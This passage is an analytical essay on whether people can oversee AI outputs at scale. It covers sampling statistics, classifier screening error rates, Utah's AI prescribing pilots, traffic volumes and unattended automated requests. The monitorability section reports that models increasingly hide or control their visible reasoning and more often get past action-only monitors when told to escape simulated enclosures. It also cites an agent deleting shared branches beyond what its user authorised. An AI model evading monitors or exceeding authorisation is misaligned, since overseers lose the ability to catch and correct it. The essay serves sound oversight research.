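The point about shared weights matters most at high volume. Suppose a service translates N letters and each has a probability p of containing a serious error. The expected number of errors is Np, whoever does the translating. How far the actual number may stray from it depends on ρ, the correlation between errors in any two letters:

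variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a million letters and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of bad letters is 1,000. If errors are independent, as they might roughly be with thousands of separate translators, the correlation between errors, ρ, is zero and the standard deviation is about 32, so the total will almost certainly be close to 1,000. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 3,160, more than three times the expected number of errors. Most batches may then have fewer errors than average, while an occasional batch has far more.

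Human staff can also make mistakes that spread when they control something many others depend on. Barrett and colleagues point to the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Ordinary oversight of people failed in both cases. An organisation that wants to treat AI like staff should therefore compare it with an engineer who can update every machine at once, whose work needs far closer checking than a single letter from a nurse.

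Correlated errors can be easier for an overseer to find and correct. If a model mistranslates a common phrase the same way every time, one attentive reader can discover a fault that affects thousands of letters, and a single correction may fix them all. Correlated errors therefore invalidate the comparison with ordinary staff, but they don't show that every output needs its own reader. Having no readers is still dangerous, because the same mistake can go out in every letter until it harms a patient.

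## The view that sampling and automated screening can stand in for reading everything

If a model makes the same mistake in every letter it writes, a reader who checks a few dozen will probably notice it. People who think sampling and automated screening are enough base their argument on this. They can accept that nobody oversaw an individual letter that went unread, but they claim that a small team can still oversee the letters as a whole.

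### Factories, auditors and platforms

Most large operations already rely on sampling or automated screening. A fuse factory can't test every fuse, because the test destroys it. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many items an inspector should test from each batch, and how many failures should lead the inspector to reject it. It would be strange to call the factory unsupervised because it ships most of its fuses untested. Financial auditors test a company's controls and examine a sample of its transactions rather than every invoice, looking harder at the large or odd ones, and investors rely on the auditors' signed opinion. Social media platforms scan posts with software and show human moderators a small share.

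Sampling also works well at high volume. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items are in it and hardly at all on the total number of items, which is why a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. A central team that reads 10,000 outputs a day covers a shrinking share of a growing service, but its estimate of the error rate stays as precise as before.

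The clinic could use almost the same method as the factory. Suppose its software translates 1,000 letters overnight and holds them until a bilingual nurse has read 60, chosen at random. If 5% of the letters contain a serious error, the chance that all 60 are free of one is 0.95^60, or under 5%, so five hours of reading would almost certainly stop a batch that bad. But if only one letter is wrong, the nurse has a 6% chance of picking it.

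A chat service can't do quite the same, because it delivers each output within seconds and has no batch to hold back. Sampling can improve later outputs, but it doesn't correct the ones already delivered. The comparison with auditing is also weaker than it looks, because audits work partly by deterrence. Staff take more care over their expenses when they know somebody may check them, but the prospect of a check doesn't deter a model from changing "five days" to "one day" by mistake.

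### How AI providers watch their traffic

AI providers do most of their monitoring with classifiers, programs that sort inputs or outputs into acceptable and suspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering either automated safeguards or human review. For example, a classifier can block an output or queue it for staff to review.

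Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives unusually detailed figures for one such system. It screens the actions of a programming agent that runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. By default the agent asks the user's permission before acting, but in auto mode a classifier, itself a language model, decides instead. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go through without a check. The classifier receives the remaining actions along with the user's messages.

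The system works in two stages. The first gives a fast yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage, in which the model reasons about the action before deciding. In one case the company wants the system to catch, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of some code), and the agent started deleting branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

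Classifiers screen for problems that someone has already described. Anthropic built Clio, introduced in December 2024, to find out what else is in its traffic. Clio uses a language model to identify features of each conversation, such as its topic, and then groups similar conversations. A model writes a title and short description for each group, leaving out personal details, and analysts browse the descriptions without opening the conversations. Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations with Claude.

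Clio can reveal harm that a careful reader of single requests would miss. In one case it exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though none of the conversations looked bad alone. It also helped the company find harmless conversations that its classifiers were flagging, such as job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés. But to protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that are too small, so it is least useful for rare events. It also mainly describes what people use Claude for. An analyst could learn from a group labelled "translating medical letters" that clinics use Claude for this, but not whether the dosing instructions were translated correctly.

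### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a fraction p of a service's outputs is harmful, and a team reads n of them at random. Each one is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team finds nothing, it can rule out any p large enough to make that result very unlikely. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which puts the limit at the p for which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

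(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a team reads a sample of n outputs and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that prevalence, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A service might return 2.5 billion outputs a day, roughly the volume OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in 2025. If a team reads 10,000 of them and finds nothing harmful, the rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 750,000 that day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. Any particular harmful output had a 1 in 250,000 chance of being read by the team.

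This assumes that the readers recognise every harmful output they see. If they let through a fraction m of them, a random output leads to a finding only with probability p(1 − m), and the bound loosens to

p < 3 / [n(1 − m)].

With a miss rate of 50%, the 10,000 clean readings are consistent with up to 1.5 million harmful outputs a day. As the miss rate approaches 100%, the bound disappears, because a reviewer who misses every harmful output will find every sample clean. A team that doesn't know its miss rate can't tell how many harmful outputs a clean sample rules out, which is a good reason to plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

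Reading more outputs lowers the bound, but slowly. To bring it down to 1,000 harmful outputs a day, readers who never miss a harmful output would need to read 7.5 million outputs and find none harmful. They could accumulate these readings over time. A year of clean daily samples would total 3.65 million outputs and lower the bound to about 2,050 a day, provided that the service stayed the same throughout. A provider that releases a new model every few months can't safely count readings from earlier models.

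A random sample can also miss rare kinds of output entirely. Suppose that one output in 100,000 is a medical letter translated into Portuguese, which makes 25,000 a day. A sample of 10,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of containing none of these letters, so the team would probably miss the problem even if every letter were wrong. The team could instead sample each kind of output separately, and 300 Portuguese medical letters without an error would put the error rate for that kind below 1%. However, someone would first have to think of sampling those letters as a separate kind.

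Sampling is very good at finding common faults, but it can't be relied on to catch rare ones. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful outputs, and the chance of it containing none is below 1 in 20,000. The provider will still have sent out 2.5 million harmful outputs that day, but it will know about the problem and can fix it. If the rate is one in a million, the same sample has a 1% chance of containing any of the day's 2,500 harmful outputs.

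### What screening every output catches

Software can read all 2.5 billion outputs, so automated screening seems well suited to finding rare harms. Its value depends on what share of harmful items it misses and what share of harmless items it flags. Anthropic tested a two-stage classifier that screens an AI agent's actions. With both stages running, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

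Those rates describe a programming agent's actions, so applying them to a chat service's outputs is only an illustration. If one output in a million is harmful, 2.5 billion outputs include 2,500 harmful ones, and the rates would give the following results.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful outputs caught | 2,335 | 2,075 |
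| Harmful outputs missed | 165 | 425 |
| False alarms | 212.5 million | 10 million |
| False alarms per catch | about 91,000 | about 4,800 |

The slower stage misses 260 harmful outputs that the earlier stage caught, but it clears more than 200 million harmless ones that the earlier stage flagged. Even so, only about one in 4,800 of the remaining flags is real. The classifier is not especially bad, but harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than real ones. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.2 million.

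The practical effect depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If people review them, a team that can read 10,000 a day will find about two harmful ones. That is very few, but it is about 200 times what the same team would find in a random sample, so software clearly makes limited reading time more useful. Nearly all the 2,075 harmful outputs that the classifier caught would still be waiting for review.

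If the software blocks what it flags, it stops all 2,075 without waiting for a person, but it also blocks one in 250 harmless outputs. In Claude Code that is usually tolerable, because the agent gets a note explaining the refusal and tries another way. But a patient whose letter is blocked could miss the operation. Blocking therefore suits work that is easy to retry.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These were real cases of an agent trying to help its user, and Anthropic calls the resulting rate "the honest number". In a separate test, the same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous act but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

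Few real misses are known because they are hard to find. In the example, the 425 missed outputs lie among nearly 2.5 billion that the classifier passed. A team that read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1 in 590 chance of finding any of the missed outputs. Sampling therefore can't establish how many rare harms a screen lets through, so providers have to rely on known cases and artificial ones.

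Screening also finds only what somebody built it to find. A filter for dangerous content would pass the mistranslated blood-thinner letter because its text is polite and ordinary. The software would have to compare the letter with the English original to catch the error. Sampling can turn up problems that nobody anticipated, but only common ones, so a rare, unanticipated harm can get past both screening and sampling.

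### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot in Utah moves from full review to sampling in set stages. In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they are issued. For the next 400, the AI issues the prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes as weekly. The doctor's role therefore changes from a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, to an auditor.

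The rule of three shows how much evidence each step rests on. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 clean prescriptions it is below 0.6%. If the doctors overlook a quarter of the errors, those limits rise to 4% and 0.8%. This evidence may well be enough for an acne cream that a patient can stop using, especially as the program refers severe and complex cases to a human doctor, but it would be weak for blood thinners.

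An earlier Utah pilot covers more serious medicines. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician first wrote. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. If they find no errors, that would put the error rate below 1.2% after the first group and below 0.24% after both.

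Those limits apply to renewals as a whole. Bruce puts the number of eligible medications at nearly 200, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule, under which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then check a random 10%. Under that rule, each class would have its own 1.2% limit.

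A 10% sample is also a far larger share than a large chat service could review. A single bad renewal has a one in ten chance of review, and if 30 patients receive bad renewals for the same reason, the chance that reviewers see none of them is about 4%. Utah can review this share because the pilot is small. At a million renewals, 10% would require 100,000 physician reviews.

Utah has moved more slowly than the timetable might suggest. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office knew of no serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated none of the reported disagreements between its AI and its clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds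 that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months of results. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, whose miss rate is unknown and whose employer has an interest in the result. The state has begun an independent review.

Some doctors wanted the pilot stopped before it got that far. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter on 20 April strongly recommending its suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day. The pilot was still in its first phase when the five-month results came out in May.

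### Limiting what arrives for review

Utah could also have kept full review and let the AI handle only as many renewals as its physicians could read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, develops a general version of this idea for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes it cheap to submit more and longer documents. Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review of everything is possible only if

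V × L ≤ C.

Naito would keep to this limit by having the institution score each submission on features that predict how long its review will take. A patent application with 50 claims, a 120-page specification and 80 references would score much higher than one with three claims and ten pages. The institution would cap the total score it admits in each period, and anyone who exceeded the cap would have to use a slower route, for example by accepting a waiting time tied to their identity. Nobody would judge what the submissions say, because an AI judge could make the mistakes that review exists to catch, and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect.

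The case for a cap rests on compound growth. If the load grows by a fraction g each year, a one-time k-fold increase in capacity delays overload by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. Naito calculates that, at 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4. The same formula applies to screening. An organisation that could once read everything, and now reads only the 0.4% that software flags, has cut its load 250-fold. If its volume doubles every year, the queue will again exceed what its readers can handle in about eight years.

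Naito's model has not been calibrated on real institutions, and under its assumed ranges the cap gives a median of three more years than strengthening review alone. The cap suits only places where anyone can submit, mistakes do severe harm, no mechanical check is adequate and a person is accountable for the result. Naito excludes a hospital whose fixed staff use AI on their own patients, because the caseload already limits the volume. Most chat replies never enter a review queue, so a cap on them would have to limit use itself, and a provider that limited use to what its reviewers could handle would lose customers to one that didn't. The proposal is more promising for the organisations that receive AI outputs than for the companies that generate them.

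### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

All the screening figures above treat the miss rate as fixed, but it may be rising. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. It finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

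One of these properties is visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which accompanies the report, finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

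Anthropic's auto-mode classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it isn't directly affected when that reasoning becomes less informative. But UK AISI also tested monitors that see only actions, and recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier ones did when told to escape from weak simulated enclosures. Because these agents were instructed to misbehave, the result provides little evidence about honest mistakes in ordinary text, such as a translation requested by a clerk. Still, it means that a miss rate measured on today's models may not hold for models released months later.

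A provider might not notice the change. If the miss rate in the earlier example doubled to 34%, the classifier would catch 1,650 harmful outputs instead of 2,075, but the total number of flags would fall by only about 0.004%, far less than it would vary from one day to the next. A provider that relies on screening therefore has to retest its classifier on fresh cases with each new model.

### Whether screening is human oversight

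Defenders of screening can say that the classifier is a tool that people control. They decide what it looks for, set how cautious it is, measure its errors and read some of what it flags. A building manager who relies on smoke alarms is still looking after the building. Even Sterz and colleagues, who set demanding conditions for effective oversight, recommend tools that select outputs for human attention. By this reasoning, the clinic's director, who keeps letters about medicine away from the model, is doing the same job as an engineer who writes that rule into a filter.

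This view is persuasive when an alarm prompts a person to look, but less so when the software makes the decision. Anthropic, for example, describes its classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". Naito objects that a system that is only probably right needs checking too. If the person accountable for the outputs approves them by relying on a verifier that nobody has checked, that person is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

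Naito's objection can be partly answered, because people can test a verifier without repeating its work. Anthropic tested its classifier this way and published the result. It considers the classifier a large improvement for users who had been letting the agent act with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who had been reading every action carefully. The company sensibly doesn't recommend it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

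Whether screening counts as human oversight therefore depends on what people still do. Those who choose the rules, test the classifier on new cases and can change or switch off the service oversee the stream as a whole, much as the fuse inspector oversees production, but not the individual outputs that the software passes or blocks by itself. The software may screen those outputs better than a tired clerk would, which is a reason to trust it but not evidence that a human was watching.

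In auto mode, whether a person is consulted after repeated blocks depends on how Claude Code is run. If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. When Claude Code runs as a background process, there is no user to ask, so the software ends the process.

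## How many requests there are and how many anyone could read

The best-known measure of AI traffic is the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, 330 million of them from the United States. Gizmodo reported that the daily total had been one billion eight months earlier. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts the rate at about 29,000 messages a second, from more than 700 million weekly users.

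OpenAI has updated its user count several times since then, but apparently not its message count. After August 2026, Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a software vendor's tracker, still listed 2.5 billion messages a day as the latest official figure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of usage statistics updated in October 2026, breaks messages down by topic, age group and country but gives no total.

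User numbers suggest that the total has grown well beyond 2.5 billion. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and more than a billion active users by the end of July, though the July figure covers all its products (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). In mid-2025 each weekly user sent about 3.6 messages a day on average, and at that rate 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. The average may have risen since, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It may also have fallen, if the newest users send fewer messages.

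*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Fry also said ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries, the kind people would once have typed into a search engine, is now about a fifth of Google's query volume. Gizmodo estimated that Google handled 14 to 16 billion searches a day in 2025. A fifth of that is about 3 billion, which is more than ChatGPT's total daily messages that July. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two services. Google's volume may also have changed. The 2.5 billion figure is firm but old, so any calculation based on it probably understates how much there now is to read.

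ChatGPT is also only one service. The measurement company Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Google Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

### Token counts from Google and OpenAI

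Google mostly publishes its volume in tokens. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the monthly total across the company's products at 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Developers and businesses used about 19 billion tokens a minute through an API that May, or some 820 trillion a month. If the company's total includes API use, that was about a quarter of it.

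API traffic at Google and OpenAI has grown much faster than their user numbers. Google's models processed 7 billion tokens a minute through direct API use in the autumn of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and nearly 32 billion a year later. OpenAI (2025) said at its developer conference that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. In March 2026 it was processing more than 15 billion.

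| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google API tokens a minute | 7 billion (Q3 2025) | nearly 32 billion (Q3 2026) | about 4.5 times | Alphabet; Rijo |
| Gemini app monthly users | 650 million (Q3 2025) | over 1 billion (Q3 2026) | about 1.5 times | Rijo |
| OpenAI API tokens a minute | 6 billion (October 2025) | over 15 billion (March 2026) | about 2.5 times | OpenAI; OpenAI |
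| ChatGPT weekly users | over 800 million (October 2025) | over 900 million (March 2026) | about 1.1 times | OpenAI; OpenAI |

The comparison is loose because app users and companies that build on an API are different customers. Still, anyone who looked only at user growth would miss most of the growth in what the models process.

### Why tokens, messages and users do not convert

When the clinic's clerk pastes in one letter, the totals go up by one user, one message, one request and roughly 800 tokens, half for the English letter and half for the Portuguese. Google's figure of 32 billion tokens a minute could mean 40 million requests a minute if every request were that size, or only 320,000 if the average request held 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel.

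Conversations make the relation harder to pin down. A chat model doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so the software usually sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Suppose that each turn, meaning the user's message and the reply, adds *a* tokens. The model processes *a* tokens on the first turn, 2*a* on the second and so on, so over *k* turns it processes

a + 2a + … + ka = a × k(k + 1)/2.

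A conversation of ten 500-token turns contains 5,000 tokens, but the total processed is 27,500 if each turn includes processing all the earlier text again. Providers can store and reuse some of the computation for the earlier text, and Pichai does not explain whether Google's totals count repeated text in full.

User totals don't show how much each person uses a service. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week and someone who uses it all day each count as one weekly user. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's top token user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At 800 tokens each, that would be 125 million patient letters a month.

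A count of user messages can understate the number of model requests, because the software may call a model several times before it shows the user one reply. Growth rates are even less helpful, because they don't give a number of requests without a starting figure. For example, OpenAI reported an eightfold rise in business use of ChatGPT in December 2025 (TechBriefly, 2025), but that alone doesn't show how many requests businesses made.

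For oversight, the number of requests is the number of outputs somebody would have to judge. The number of tokens gives a rough idea of how long the reading would take, and the number of users is the number of people who might do it.

### Why tokens grow faster than use

Models can process more tokens even if people don't use them more often. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning models, which tend to write longer responses. Longer conversations also add tokens, and by the formula above, doubling a conversation from 10 turns to 20 nearly quadruples its total. People also give models longer documents, and agents may process a lot of text for one instruction.

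Price also affects how many requests there are. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its low-cost model, by 80% in July 2026, under pressure from customers trying to keep their bills down. When tokens cost that little, a business can afford to run a model over every invoice or email it receives, including those no employee would have had time to open. Use can also rise quickly while the workforce stays roughly the same size. Inside Google, the company's AI developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May.

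People are making more requests as well as longer ones. In the year to May 2026, the Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million, and Pichai said that daily requests grew over sevenfold. Requests per monthly user therefore roughly tripled. Part of that rise came from people opening the app on more days, since Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that daily users had tripled in a year. Requests per daily user would still have more than doubled.

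The average Gemini user had about three times as many answers to check as a year earlier, so a user who spent the same total time checking would have spent about a third as long on each. This weakens the argument that review keeps pace with volume because every new user is also a new reader. That argument holds if the number of requests per user stays the same as more people join.

### How many readers it would take

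Suppose that a service returns N outputs a day, that a person needs t seconds to read one, and that each reader works h hours a day. The number of readers it needs is

R = N × t / (3,600 × h).

With 2.5 billion outputs a day, 30 seconds to review each one, and reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, R is about 2.6 million people. A five-day week would raise it to about 3.6 million.

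A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 125 words in thirty seconds, which is enough to read a short answer but not to check it against a source. If reviewers spent five minutes on each message, as the clinic's nurse does on each letter, it would take 26 million people to review a day of ChatGPT messages at July 2025 volume.

Even a more realistic team of a thousand people, spending 30 seconds on each output, could read only 960,000 a day, or about one in 2,600. Reading a random sample of 10,000 a day would take only ten or 11 people, so cost gives a provider little excuse for not doing it. If a classifier screened the outputs with the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier, reading every flagged output would take about 10,400 people, which a large company could hire.

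Token counts lead to larger numbers. At 0.75 words per token, Google's 32 billion API tokens a minute are 24 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 96 million people reading continuously, or 288 million in eight-hour shifts. Divided among everyone on Earth, that would be about 17 minutes of reading per person each day.

This figure overstates how much there is to review because it counts inputs as well as outputs. It may also include conversation history that the software has sent repeatedly, and hidden reasoning that a reviewer might reasonably skip. Nobody outside Google can tell from these figures alone what share of the 32 billion tokens is new output. If it were a tenth, reading it would still take 9.6 million people working without a break. That estimate covers only one company's API traffic and allows no time for thinking about it.

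The same arithmetic applies to a single customer. Pichai said in July 2026 that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. Reading a trillion tokens in a year would take about 17,000 people working eight hours a day, every day. If outputs were a tenth of the total, reading only those would take about 1,700 people. Some of these firms employ far more people than that, but they presumably bought AI to save staff time, and few would assign 1,700 employees to read its output.

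No large provider could therefore have a central team read every request, and many of its biggest customers couldn't either. Any claim of oversight by the provider has to rest on the small share of requests its staff do read and on how they choose them.

### What providers publish about staff reading

The volume announcements are little help in finding that share. Pichai's remarks in May and July cover tokens, developers and users, and OpenAI's Signals page covers what people ask for and where they live. None gives the number of conversations that employees opened, the number that software flagged for them, or the number they acted on.

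Three figures would be enough to work out the share. Let f be the fraction of outputs that software flags, q the fraction of flagged outputs that staff read, and r the fraction they read in random samples. Ignoring the small overlap between the two groups, the share of traffic that staff read is

s = f × q + r.

If f is 0.4%, q is 10% and there is no random sample, s is 0.04%. At 2.5 billion outputs a day, that is a million outputs to read each day, which would take about 1,040 people at 30 seconds per output. If staff read only 1% of the flags, about 100 people could do it. Both values of q are made up, but they show how widely two providers could differ while both truthfully saying that people review flagged conversations. A provider could publish all three figures without revealing anything about any user.

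To study how people's use grows, OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of users with recently created accounts and used a classifier to sort their messages into 53 categories. Like Anthropic's Clio, this method shows what people ask for but not whether the answers were right, so it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed the outputs.

What staff can read also depends on what the provider stores and what it has promised its customers. If a service deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor can't go back to a letter from two months ago. If it stores nothing, an output can only be checked while the request is running, and in practice software has to do that. A hospital might also have good reason to insist on a contract that stops the provider's employees from reading its patients' letters. Such a contract protects patients' privacy, but the hospital needs to know that it is then the only organisation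 that can review the translations.

### When no employee reads an output

Even if no employee of the provider reads a conversation, the user may read it carefully. According to UNU, over 70% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. When someone asks for a recipe or about a rash, usually no manager or colleague checks the answer, so the person who asked is the only human likely to review it.

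The person who made a request generally has time to read the reply. The average weekly user in mid-2025 sent 3.6 messages a day, so spending half a minute on each reply would have taken less than two minutes. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT users were spending 17 minutes a day in the app that November. A provider would need 2.6 million employees to do this reading, but it is a light task when 700 million people share it, so volume alone doesn't show that ordinary chat goes unread. Having enough time doesn't prove that users judge what they read, and some listen to replies instead of reading them. According to ClawBeat, about 250 million people a week use ChatGPT by voice, and those who hear an answer may find it harder to go back over a detail such as a dose.

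At work, more people may depend on the same output. If under 30% of 2.5 billion daily messages concerned work, there were fewer than 750 million work messages a day. UNU reports that 56% of work messages asked the model to perform a task, which would be fewer than 420 million a day. Many of these tasks will have produced a letter, a summary or a piece of code for someone else. OpenAI's business customers say its products save them 40 to 60 minutes a day, but TechBriefly notes that this leaves out the time they spend fixing outputs, so the figure doesn't show how much checking they do.

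Outputs from API requests are the most likely to have no reader, because the software that sent the request may pass the reply straight to another program. The volume figures don't show how often this happens. An output that does reach a person may still go unreviewed. When the clinic's software translates letters overnight, nobody at the provider or the clinic reads them, but the patient does. The patient may read the instruction about the blood thinner closely, but has no English original to compare it with and may not learn of the mistake until arriving for the operation.

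## Whether a person stands behind each request

At nine in the evening, after the staff have gone home, a scheduler on the clinic's server starts the translation program. A scheduler is software that runs other programs at set times, and the engineer chose this time months ago. The program searches the appointments database for letters due to go out the next day, then loops through them, sending one request for each letter it finds.

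Each request includes an API key, a long string of characters that the AI provider uses to identify which account to bill. The engineer saved the key on the server, where the program can use it at any hour. The provider can tell from the key that the request came from the clinic's account, but not whether anyone was at a keyboard.

Some requests fail because the provider is busy or the connection drops. The program then waits one second before trying again, then two, then four if the failures continue. If a fraction q of attempts fail at random and the program keeps trying until it succeeds, it sends an average of 1/(1 − q) requests per letter, or about 1.02 when q is 2%. The program may also try again when a reply has the wrong form, such as a translation with a comment at the top. The software throws that reply away before anyone can read it.

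The program may then send the translation and the English original to a second model and instruct it to score the translation out of ten. If the score is low, the first model translates the letter again. One letter can easily use four requests, two for translations and two for scores. The scores are outputs too, and usually nobody reads them unless something has already gone wrong.

An event can also trigger a request. When a patient emails to change an appointment, the clinic's mail software might pass the message to a model, which labels it "rescheduling" and drafts a reply. An engineer decided in advance how the software handles emails, but the patient's email determines when the request is sent. Businesses use models for this kind of work. In a sample of a million API records from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that sorting emails into set categories made up 0.23% of records and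 drafting replies to business emails 0.28%. For comparison, the ten most common tasks together made up 32%.

When the answers aren't needed right away, the software can submit its requests together as a batch. OpenAI launched a batch service in April 2024 that took up to 50,000 requests in one file, aimed to return the results within 24 hours and charged half the usual price. Anthropic and Google later offered the same discount for a similar wait. Often nobody is waiting to read the replies to these discounted requests.

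### A million complaints

Suppose an analyst at a large online marketplace wants to know what a million customers have complained about. The analyst writes an instruction that lists 12 categories, tries it on 100 complaints, reads the results and rewords two of the categories. One command then starts the full job. The software splits the complaints into 20 files of 50,000 and submits them. One model labels each complaint and a second model grades each label. About 2% of attempts fail and are retried, which brings the total to about 2.04 million requests. The next morning, the analyst reads 200 of the labels.

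The marketplace likes the results, so the analyst schedules the same job to run every night on the million complaints that arrived that day. For the first 20 working days, the analyst reads 200 labels each morning. They look fine, so the analyst stops. Excluding the trial, the two jobs compare as follows after a year.

| | One-off job | Nightly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts that start the requests | 1 | 1 |
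| Complaints classified | 1 million | 365 million |
| Requests sent | 2.04 million | 745 million |
| Labels a person reads | 200 | 4,000 |
| Share of labels read | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |

A more generous count of human acts would include writing the instruction, running the trial and rewording the categories. That might bring the total to a dozen, which is still negligible beside 745 million. One person working full-time would need just over four years to read one night's complaints and labels at 30 seconds each.

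For the one-off job, this may not matter much. The labels feed a chart that shows how many complaints concern billing, delivery and so on, and a manager who reads it can tolerate a few thousand wrong labels if the errors are scattered. But because the nightly job produces new labels every morning, the marketplace might start using them to handle complaints, sending those labelled "product safety" to a specialist team and answering the rest with a standard apology. If a customer then writes that a heater has started to smoke, and the model labels the complaint "late delivery", the customer gets an apology for the delay without any employee having read the complaint or its label. The requests are the same as before, and the analyst who wrote the instruction may not know that a colleague has started using the labels this way.

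### How far a request is from a human act

Requests differ in how much the last person to act knew about them. The table lists four common kinds, from the closest to a human act to the furthest.

| Kind of request | Example | Who determines the input | Who determines the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | A clerk pastes a letter into a chat window | The clerk | The clerk |
| Hidden request behind a click | An employee opens a long email and a summary appears above it | The sender of the email | The employee, perhaps unknowingly |
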